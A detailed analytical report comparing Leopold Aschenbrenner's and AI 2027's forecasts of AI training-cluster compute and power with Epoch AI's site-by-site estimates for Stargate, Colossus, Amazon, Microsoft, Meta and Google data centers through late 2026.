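Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, doubling every 7.2 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had grown more slowly, doubling every nine months since 2019. At that rate, the GPT-4 cluster's 10,000 H100e in August 2022 would have grown to about 400,000 by August 2026, rather than the million he predicted.

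Growth since then has been close to his rate. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a table of every site that had held the record for computing capacity since August 2024, and fitted a trend of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The table below omits the first entry, a Google site with 80,000 H100e, and adds two later estimates for Colossus 2. Every row shows capacity already operating. The last column shows Aschenbrenner's trend, counted strictly from August 2022.

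| Date | Largest site | Estimated H100e | Aschenbrenner's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | 590,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 630,000 |
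| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 780,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 830,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,370,000 |

This is close for a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of it must be luck. When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random within their likely errors and refitted the trend a thousand times, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The levels are better evidence than the fitted rate. Aschenbrenner predicted 100,000 H100e for 2024, and Colossus 1 had that many in September of that year. He predicted a million for 2026, and Colossus 2 passed that in about June. He also expected a cost in the tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the capital cost of the site at $35.8 billion in August.

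All of this assumes that the largest site is also the largest training cluster, which satellite images can't establish. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, so one training run is unlikely to use all 1.5 million H100e. Abilene is a better candidate, because Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its only user. It had about 510,000 H100e in May 2026 and a little over a million by early November. If OpenAI can use the whole campus for one run, a million-H100e training cluster, rather than just a site of that size, arrived up to three months after August 2026, still within the year Aschenbrenner named.

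### Power per H100-equivalent

Situational Awareness forecasts a 2026 cluster that needs 1 GW including cooling, so it should be compared with facility power. New Carlisle went from 626 to 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, or about 1.1 GW of facility power at the standard multiplier. Three sites are now above 1 GW, and Colossus 2 has about 1.7 GW. The power forecast for 2026 was therefore met slightly early, although Epoch AI's dates for power can be wrong by six months.

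These figures are for capacity, because a photograph of a chiller doesn't show how heavily it is used and Epoch AI has no meter readings. At Epoch AI's typical rate of 60 to 80% average use, Colossus 2 would draw between 1.0 and 1.4 GW, and New Carlisle between 0.75 and 1.0 GW. The prediction also holds on this stricter measure, but only because of Colossus 2.

The power record has grown more slowly than the compute record. Epoch AI estimates that the power record has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 2.7. Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kW per H100e in every year, so he forecast that power would grow as fast as compute, by a factor of 3.2 a year. The power record could grow more slowly and still reach a gigawatt by the year he forecast because it started higher. The largest site already had 237 MW of IT power in August 2024, while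 he had put the largest cluster at 100 MW in about 2024.

Power has grown more slowly than compute mainly because newer chips need less electricity for the same work. The Colossus sites are the best place to measure this because the company has disclosed the types and numbers of chips there. At most other sites, Epoch AI estimates compute from the site's power and an assumed chip type, so the ratio of compute to power only reflects that assumption. New Carlisle is included for comparison.

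| Site | Main chips | IT power per H100e | With cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 1.39 kW | 1.95 kW |
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | H100, H200 and Blackwell | 1.23 kW | 1.72 kW |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | Amazon Trainium2 | 1.27 kW | 1.52 kW |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | 0.84 kW | 1.18 kW |

The June 2026 row uses Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* figures of 276,000 H100e and 340 MW. The estimates with cooling again use the standard multipliers and may be somewhat high.

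Between Colossus 1 in September 2024 and Colossus 2 in June 2026, the IT power needed for each H100e fell by a factor of about 1.6, or 1.3 times a year. An improvement of 1.4 times a year would fully explain the gap between the two trends. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the starting point of the power series, Google's 237 MW site at Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024. That site needed about 3 kW for each H100e. Colossus 1 overtook it on compute within weeks with only 139 MW, so it set a record for compute but not for power. From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, power grew by 2.9 times a year, much closer to Aschenbrenner's rate.

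Situational Awareness's flat 1 kW was too low for 2024 and is still a little low for the best sites of 2026. By 2028 it could be about double the real figure, and the test of the forecast's next row depends heavily on whether it is.

### The 2028 prediction

Aschenbrenner predicted a 10 GW cluster with 10 million H100e in about 2028. No such site exists, so the evidence consists of construction plans. Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists three projected records beyond Colossus 2.

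| Projected date | Site | Projected H100e | Aschenbrenner's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Goodnight | 2.0 million | 3.7 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.2 million |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 4.9 million |

Hyperion's 3.7 million would put it about three months behind the trend in *Situational Awareness*, which is at 4.9 million at the start of 2028. The gap looks much larger against the 10 million in the *Situational Awareness* table, but the trend doesn't reach that figure until August 2028.

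In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has grown by a third since then, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 1.8 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027, which would keep it level with Aschenbrenner's trend. Compute at the largest site would then barely grow for half a year. Just before the Cedar Rapids expansion opens, the largest site would have only about half the compute he predicted.

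Projected dates also tend to slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. By the standard multipliers, three have passed it, up to four months late, while Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were still at about 0.8 GW in November 2026. Epoch AI also expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, and now expects that in the second quarter of 2028. In June it expected a first phase of nearly a million H100e at Cedar Rapids by mid-November 2026, but the site is not yet among the five largest. Epoch AI was right that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026.

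Situational Awareness is much further off on power. Fairwater Wisconsin, the biggest site that Epoch AI tracks, should have 2,263 MW of IT power when it is complete in May 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Aschenbrenner's trend passes 2.7 GW in the middle of 2027, nearly a year earlier, and reaches 7.4 GW by May 2028. At Epoch AI's usual $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site would cost about $86 billion. That is also less than the hundreds of billions he expected, though not far from the $100 billion cluster he thought would probably be enough for AGI.

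Plans for 2028 fall short of even the slower growth of recent years. Epoch AI found that the three power records it projects for that year come to about half of what its trend of 2.3 times a year implies. It is unsure whether growth will slow, because it fitted the trend to only six records.

Compute can stay near Aschenbrenner's trend while power falls far below it only if chips keep getting more efficient. Hyperion would have 1,676 MW for its 3.7 million H100e, or 0.45 kW each before cooling, about half what Colossus 2 needs today. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects a similar gain in efficiency, from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW now to 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. If Hyperion opened with chips no more efficient than those in Colossus 2, it would have about 2 million H100e, and its compute would fall short of the trend by nearly as much as its power. Aschenbrenner expected better chips to provide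 more compute on the same power. Under the plans for 2028, companies would buy somewhat less compute than he predicted and far less power.

Epoch AI includes a future site only once construction has begun, so a campus that opens in late 2028 might not be on the list yet. Among the sites it had tracked by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from one year to 3.6 years, so a company that broke ground on a site of a gigawatt or two in early 2027 could still finish in time. An unlisted 10 GW campus opening by then is much less plausible. An older Epoch AI database of GPU clusters includes announced and even rumored projects, and its largest entries are two 5 GW campuses with rough dates of 2030.

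The other reply is that a company could link several campuses for one training run. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon today, though it has been demonstrated at a smaller scale. With linked campuses, the compute prediction could still come true. OpenAI is expected to use Fairwater Wisconsin (shared with Microsoft), Stargate New Mexico and Abilene. If the first two got chips as efficient as Hyperion's, the three sites together would have just under 10 million H100e in 2028. The power prediction would still fail, because reaching 10 GW, even with cooling included, would take all five of the largest sites now planned, and those have five different owners.

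## Stargate: what was announced and what has been built

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. It intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to begin "deploying $100 billion immediately", according to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman, according to ITPro's *Stargate project*. The planned investment was five times that of the $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI project Aschenbrenner had cited, but it would be spread over many sites.

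### The announcements after January 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW more in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. In September, OpenAI (2025) named five new sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a Midwest location later identified as Wisconsin. It put the total at nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion, and said it would secure the rest of a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" by the end of the year.

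The September figures are hard to add up. OpenAI expected over 5.5 GW from the Oracle sites and a possible expansion at Abilene, plus 1.5 GW from Milam and Lordstown. Adding the 1.2 GW already planned for Abilene would bring the total to more than 8 GW, but OpenAI probably included Abilene in the 5.5 GW. It also counted projects with CoreWeave, a cloud company, toward the total.

OpenAI added a Michigan site later in 2025, and its investment plans rose to $450 billion over three years, according to REBusinessOnline's *OpenAI Plans to Build Data Center Near Ann Arbor*. The largest announcement came in August 2026, when OpenAI signed a ten-year lease for an Ohio campus with 8 GW of IT power, more than all the earlier US sites combined. OpenAI expects the first capacity there in 2028, according to Axios's *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

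### Who owns and pays for the sites

By September 2025, OpenAI was calling its whole infrastructure program "Stargate", and the program's sites have different owners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes seven US sites. At five of them, a developer builds the data center, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The developers are Crusoe at Abilene, Vantage in Shackelford County and Wisconsin, Related Digital in Michigan, and, in New Mexico, STACK Infrastructure, which belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists Blue Owl as a partner at Abilene.

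Oracle therefore has to buy most of the chips before OpenAI pays to use them. It reportedly has over $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments, and its free cash flow has turned negative, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*.

SoftBank is to own the chips at Milam and Lordstown. Its subsidiary SB Energy owns the land and buildings at Milam and runs the site, while an OpenAI affiliate leases both buildings for 15 years, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*. OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026, as Oladimeji (2026) reports in *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center*.

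SB Energy will also build and own the 8 GW campus in Ohio. Nvidia, which will supply all the chips there, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier helps to finance its own customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that "OpenAI will pay the lease", Axios reports. OpenAI is expected to pay, but SB Energy wouldn't need a guarantee if everyone were sure of that. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would owe money on the site while the main customer for its chips there was in trouble.

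### Abilene, building by building

Abilene is the only Stargate site with chips running. Crusoe started clearing land there for the first two of eight buildings at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before Stargate was announced. Oracle delivered the first racks of Blackwell chips in June 2025. The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which assumes about 50,000 chips per building.

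| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe announcement, satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | State building filing, satellite image |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Satellite image, Oracle post |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle earnings call |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation from earlier buildings |

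The November figure is much less certain than the September one. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI thinks Building 3 took another seven months to start running, so it assumed Building 8 would too. In Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from late July, the last four buildings had roofs, but workers were still fitting them out. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings to OpenAI and gave no date for the other two.

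An earlier estimate of this kind was too optimistic. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were probably running. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimated start date for the next two to late May.

Whether Abilene qualifies as Aschenbrenner's million-H100e training cluster depends on Buildings 7 and 8. Oracle's statement supports a figure of 764,000 H100e, which put Abilene between three and four months behind his trend in September.

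Abilene is also slightly behind its own schedule. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that the remaining six buildings were due by the middle of the year. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the campus to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but in September it had about 0.9 GW, with six buildings running.

Even if the last buildings opened in November, the Abilene campus took almost two and a half years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, which is not unusual for a site of this size. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that Stargate is slower and more expensive than its competitors. Abilene was certainly slower than the fastest of them. Epoch AI's figures can't show whether Stargate is more expensive, because Epoch appears to use the same price per gigawatt for all the Stargate sites.

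### How Microsoft got the land next door

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2.1 GW. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion after talks over financing failed. Winter weather had also damaged liquid-cooling equipment and taken buildings offline for several days. Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect", but its statement covered the existing campus and the wider 4.5 GW agreement, not the expansion lease. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow then repeated that the companies were not going ahead with the lease.

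Sachin Katti, who manages OpenAI's computing buildout, said the company had considered the expansion but preferred to put the capacity elsewhere. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, gave the more specific reason that power for the new buildings was about a year away. Nvidia would be selling its newer Rubin chips by then, so OpenAI would have been committing to buildings full of older ones. This is compatible with Katti's account. The prospect of older chips would also make lenders cautious, so the failed financing may have been part of the same problem.

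Microsoft then signed an agreement with Crusoe for 900 MW on the adjacent land. Epoch AI projects about 1.5 million H100e there by November 2027. The cancellation made OpenAI's campus smaller but may have had little effect on the world's total compute, because Microsoft took the site within weeks.

### The other sites

None of the other sites had chips running as of Epoch AI's latest estimates. The table uses those estimates, which are several months old for some sites.

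| Site | Planned IT power | Planned H100e | Expected operation | State when last observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | First building August 2027, last November 2028 | Steel frames for three buildings (April 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | Whole site late 2028 | Foundation work (February 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 214 MW | 0.5 million | March 2027 | Roof mostly in place (July 2026) |
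| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | 2.5 million | Whole site end of 2028 | Steel and roofing on first building (March 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | 2.9 million | Whole site end of 2028 | Groundwork for first building (March 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 2.6 million | Whole site end of 2028 | Two buildings half roofed (July 2026) |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | 1,000 MW | 2.0 million | First 200 MW December 2026, rest January 2028 | Two buildings partly built (November 2025) |

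Some companies quote facility power instead, so Milam's 857 MW is the same project as SB Energy's 1.2 GW.

The New Mexico campus is the largest of these sites and has the most visible trouble. On September 24, 2026, Oracle sent STACK a force majeure notice, which can excuse a company from its obligations when events outside its control stop a project. The notice protects Oracle if the campus fails to open in 2028 as planned, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*. Oracle later said that such notices don't by themselves establish a delay. Still, the site was waiting for an air permit and a gas pipeline whose expected opening had slipped to February 2027. Investors also seem worried, since a loan of about $18 billion for the project has reportedly been trading below face value, as Kiến Thức reports in *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ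 USD mắc kẹt*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated a week before the notice, projected 5.1 million H100e by the fourth quarter of 2028, a date that now looks doubtful.

Sources conflict on whether Lordstown will get a data center. In September 2025, OpenAI said that SoftBank had broken ground there and that the data center was on track to open in 2026. Satellite images show land clearing only from October, and no visible construction in February 2026. The city has since banned new data-center proposals, and Baxtel reports that the former General Motors factory is now expected to make data-center equipment instead. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* describes active construction and a mostly finished roof in July 2026, and projects that a data center will open in March 2027. Epoch AI had no direct figure for the site's size, so it estimated one by subtracting Milam's 1.2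 GW from the 1.5 GW that OpenAI had announced for the two sites together, and allowing for cooling. Lordstown is only 3% of the US total in IT power, so it hardly affects the comparison with either forecast.

The slip is longer at Milam. OpenAI said in September 2025 that Milam and Lordstown could reach their combined 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts full operation at the end of 2028, 21 months later. Nobody has announced a delay of that length. Epoch AI first estimated January 2028 from how long other large sites had taken, then chose a later date because delays are more common than early finishes. According to state filings, the first building was due for delivery by October 2026, so part of the campus could open well before 2028.

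Vantage said it would hand over the first building in Shackelford County in late 2026. Texas filings list February 2027 as its completion date, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. The Shackelford campus is only 20 km from the original Abilene campus, so the two would be natural candidates for linking into one training cluster. Together they would have about 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2028.

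The Michigan and Wisconsin sites have no reported delays, but both are at an early stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* starts from December 2027, when the utility DTE is due to supply the maximum load, and adds a year because the contract permits an extension. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* takes its end-of-2028 date from the project's environmental analysis.

### How much of the announced capacity is running

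Abilene and the six other US sites in Epoch AI's records have a combined 6.9 GW of planned IT power. The share in operation depends on the figure used for Abilene and on whether the total includes Abu Dhabi and the new Ohio lease.

| Announced capacity counted | Planned IT power | Running in September 2026 (618 MW) | Running in November 2026 (824 MW, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US sites | 6.9 GW | 9% | 12% |
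| The same, with Abu Dhabi | 7.9 GW | 8% | 10% |
| The same, with the 8 GW Ohio lease | 15.9 GW | 4% | 5% |

The Ohio lease roughly halved the share without changing what had been built, so the share is a poor measure of whether Stargate is on schedule. Large sites take two years or more to build, and OpenAI named most of Stargate's sites in September 2025, so hardly any of those could have been running by late 2026.

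Epoch AI projects that all seven US sites will be completed before the four-year period ends in January 2029, but most with only a few weeks to spare. New Mexico accounts for a quarter of the planned IT power, so a delay there would be enough to make the whole program miss the date.

Stargate's spending is even harder to trace than its power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion to build and equip. If New Mexico costs as much per gigawatt as the other sites, all seven US sites will cost about $260 billion, far below the $400 billion or more that OpenAI gave for nearly 7 GW. OpenAI's total may include operating costs or several years of payments to Oracle, which Epoch AI would not count as construction. Neither figure shows that $500 billion has already been spent or committed to particular buildings.

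### Stargate and OpenBrain

Stargate is the closest real project to OpenBrain's network of campuses in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicted that the network would have 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW of power by late 2025, with $100 billion spent. At the end of December 2025, Stargate had two buildings at Abilene with 255,000 H100e and about 0.3 GW including cooling, at a cost of $7.8 billion. That is about a tenth of the predicted compute and a seventh of the power. Even with all eight buildings running in November 2026, Stargate would have reached only 40% of the compute predicted for late 2025.

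However, OpenAI has never depended on Stargate alone. At the end of 2025 it also used three Microsoft sites, two of them shared with Microsoft, which together had about 730,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimates. Even if OpenAI had had all three to itself, it would have had just under a million H100e including Abilene, well short of OpenBrain. OpenAI also rents from other providers, and a deal with the cloud company TensorWave will add 457 MW between 2027 and early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. A fair comparison with OpenBrain has to include OpenAI's whole fleet, which chip counts measure better than a list of sites.

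Stargate also had only one campus in operation, so it had no others to link into a single cluster, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. On Epoch AI's projected dates, Abilene, Lordstown and the first three buildings in Shackelford County would together reach 2.5 million H100e and about 2 GW, including cooling, in November 2027. Stargate alone would then be about two years behind AI 2027, or somewhat less if parts of Milam, Michigan or Wisconsin open early.

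If the later sites open on time, the seven US sites would have about 9.7 GW of facility power at the end of 2028, close to the 10 GW that Dean expects the leading company to need in December 2027. Stargate would be about a year late by that measure, though OpenAI's other suppliers could make up some of the difference. Reaching 9.7 GW by then depends on finishing more than half of the planned capacity in the last quarter of 2028.

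### The Gulf states

Aschenbrenner warned that American companies would build some of their largest clusters in the Gulf states, where authoritarian governments could gain control of the machines that run AGI. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is planned to be as large as the rumored Kuwait cluster he cited. According to The Decoder, the Emirati AI company G42 is paying for it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The site is part of a planned 5 GW campus, more than four times the size of Abilene, and OpenAI's partnership with G42 has worried US officials, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI, G42 plan world’s largest AI data facility*.

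The companies made the kind of deal he feared, but the computing power isn't in place yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists no operating capacity in November 2026 and estimates that the first 200 MW will open in December. That estimate is weak because the latest satellite image is a year old and Epoch AI judged the pace partly from another UAE data center that is more than a year late. The first phase would have about 253,000 H100e, a quarter of what Abilene has if all its buildings are running.

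Export rules may slow the rest of the site. Reported agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, which is about what the first phase needs if it uses Blackwell chips. Epoch AI projects that the site will have the equivalent of 2 million H100s by January 2028. To reach that with only one more allotment of 100,000 chips, the site would need chips that are each as fast as about 18 H100s, and a Blackwell chip is equivalent to only two and a half. Either the limit would have to be looser than reported or the full site would take longer.

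Abu Dhabi accounts for about an eighth of Stargate's planned IT power, or 6% if the new Ohio lease is included. OpenAI has so far put most of its planned capacity in the United States, and every Stargate chip now running is there. The Gulf could still get a larger share if G42 fills the 5 GW campus, but by November 2025 Epoch AI had seen construction at Stargate UAE only for the first 200 MW.

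## Colossus and the Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google campuses

Crusoe needed almost two and a half years to build Abilene, which is normal for a large campus. SpaceXAI, which began building in Memphis in 2024, has been much faster. Microsoft and Meta have mostly been slower. Google has spread its chips over so many places that none of its campuses is among the largest.

### Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 by fitting out a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, where work began on April 24, 2024. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 H100s were running on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, 131 days after work began. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives a similar figure of 122 days, though it describes the data center as built "from scratch". xAI got electricity that quickly by bringing in mobile gas generators, as Cleanview describes.

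Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, repeats the company's claim that it doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI doesn't count the second 100,000 as running until February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first. The company may have been counting chips installed but not yet switched on. In July 2025 the company added 30,000 Blackwell chips, which brought the site to 276,000 H100e and 340 MW of IT power. Capacity dipped to about 209,000 H100e that autumn while workers replaced the chillers with cooling towers, and the site hasn't grown since.

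In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. Heffernan gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. Anthropic's payments would exceed the site's estimated capital cost of $12.9 billion in less than 11 months. That seems very expensive for mostly older chips, so the price may also include part of Colossus 2, which Anthropic was due to start using in June.

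### Colossus 2

The company began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025, again next to an existing building. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with facility power at 1.4 times IT power. The last row is a projection.

| Date | IT power | Facility power (approx.) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 330 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 690 MW | 556,000 |
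| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | 1,475,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 2,140 MW | 1,824,000 |

Musk's public figures have been much higher than these. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 was operating at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026). 3DTested reported that Epoch AI's analysts replied that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power even in winter, and would probably reach 1 GW in May. The site passed 1 GW of facility power between early April and mid-June, close to their estimate, but didn't have 1 GW of IT power until November, ten months after Musk's announcement.

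Musk's own later count also suggests that his earlier claim was premature. On September 25 he posted that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips (both Blackwell models), according to Heffernan. That makes 550,000, the number in dispute eight months earlier.

SpaceX, which now owns the business, has been more careful in its financial filings. Heffernan writes that it reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" at the end of June 2026, meaning the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each one draws. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to 1.29 GW of IT power for the same month. The two figures aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI took its chip counts from another SpaceX filing. But it also checked those counts against the equipment on the site, and found enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough generation for about 900 MW.

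Musk's promises have since moved ahead of the estimates again. His September schedule implied 990,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 in November, while Epoch AI's estimate for late November corresponds to about 580,000. He now expects about 1.2 million by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. About 420,000 of those would go to two new sites across the border in Mississippi, one of them a former Spam warehouse.

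If all 1.2 million were running by then, Colossus 2 would have about 3 million H100e, twice what Aschenbrenner's trend gives for the end of 2026. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, points out that the site has only just joined the public grid and that it is unclear how much of the company's installed equipment has electricity. Given Musk's record, Epoch AI's projection of 1.8 million in February is the better guide.

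### New Carlisle

Epoch AI saw land clearing at Amazon's Indiana campus in February 2024. Amazon dates construction from September 2024 and says that seven buildings were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). By Epoch AI's dates, those buildings took over 16 months and opened in June 2025, with 398 MW of IT power.

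DataCenterNews also describes the campus as "fully operational" in October 2025. At that point, Amazon had the same seven of about 30 buildings running, with a fifth of the IT power it now plans. Four more opened in December and another five in March 2026, bringing the total to 910 MW.

The increase to 1,037 MW in October 2026 is less certain. Epoch AI's latest image is from June, so Epoch AI used the time buildings usually take to open after their roofs are finished to estimate when the next two would open. It expects the last 14 buildings in March 2028, for a total of 1,925 MW, or about 2.3 GW with cooling. Sherwood News gives a similar figure of 2.2 GW for the whole campus.

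Anthropic is the only listed user of the New Carlisle campus. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude models were running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips across three states by late October 2025. Only about half of those chips were at New Carlisle.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater Atlanta is part of a 615-acre campus that the developer QTS is building in Fayetteville, Georgia, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Land clearing began in April 2023. Microsoft had the first two buildings running in October 2025 and the other two in June 2026, bringing the total to 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. OpenAI probably trains models there. QTS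 is building two more buildings on the campus, but it is not publicly known whether Microsoft will rent them, and Epoch AI projects no further growth.

The Wisconsin site is smaller today but would be much larger when complete. Work started in July 2023, and the first building, with 369 MW, opened in April 2026, a month later than Epoch AI had projected the previous November. A second building of the same size should follow in February 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Most of the planned 2,263 MW would come from nine more buildings. Microsoft was still grading the land for them in May 2026, after changing the design. Epoch AI's completion date of May 2028 assumes that they will take an average of two years.

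### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta turned it into an AI site in early 2025, according to GlobeSt (2026). It combines ordinary buildings, rented space and weatherproof tents. The first AI buildings were running by October 2025, and the site had 368 MW of IT power in January 2026.

Growth then stalled because the tents were ready before their power supply. On August 31, 2026, an infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of the six southern tents. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but had no power because the gas plants that would supply them weren't running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the site at 471 MW on that date and 676 MW at the end of November. The November figure is less certain because it relies mostly on documents that say when two of the gas plants should be ready.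 The plan is for 1,022 MW by the third quarter of 2028.

These estimates change which site held the compute record, and when. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 490,000 H100e in late February and 760,000 in May, which made it the largest site both times. The revised estimate is 419,000 for both months. New Carlisle would therefore have held the record from December 2025 until Colossus 2 overtook it in June. In May, the largest site would have had 686,000 H100e, about 12% below Aschenbrenner's trend.

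Meta announced its Louisiana campus, Hyperion, in December 2024 as a $10 billion project on 2,250 acres, and has since bought another 1,400 acres, according to Fortune (2026). It later committed more than $50 billion and raised the planned IT capacity to 5 GW, according to Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

None of Hyperion is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that a first phase with 1,632 MW of IT power will open in January 2028, and says there is no concrete evidence yet for 5 GW at this site alone. Heffernan lists this projected capacity as already live. Meta has, however, committed money to the 5 GW plan. Fortune reports that in March 2026 it agreed to pay for seven new gas power plants in Louisiana, in addition to the three already approved. The ten plants would total 7.5 GW.

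In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* named Meta as the probable owner and user of the chips at a large QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. It also cut the campus's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, so Cedar Rapids now looks much less likely to bring the largest site back near Aschenbrenner's trend in late 2027.

### Google's campuses

Epoch AI's June 2026 table includes 17 Google sites, 14 of which had chips running by mid-month. Together the 14 had about 1.8 million H100e, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2. The largest of them, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000. The table below lists the biggest sites and plans.

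| Google site | First estimate | Mid-June 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pryor, Oklahoma | 18,000 H100e (January 2025) | 310,000 | None listed |
| Columbus, Ohio | 62,000 (March 2025) | 220,000 | 320,000 (July 2027) |
| New Albany, Ohio | 54,000 (September 2024) | 210,000 | 330,000 (December 2026) |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa | 38,000 (November 2024) | 160,000 | None listed |
| Goodnight, Texas | 0 (May 2025) | 120,000 | 2.0 million (October 2027) |
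| Fort Wayne, Indiana | 0 (September 2024) | 0 | 1.4 million (April 2028) |

No other company is listed as a user of these sites, which serve Google's own AI lab, Google DeepMind.

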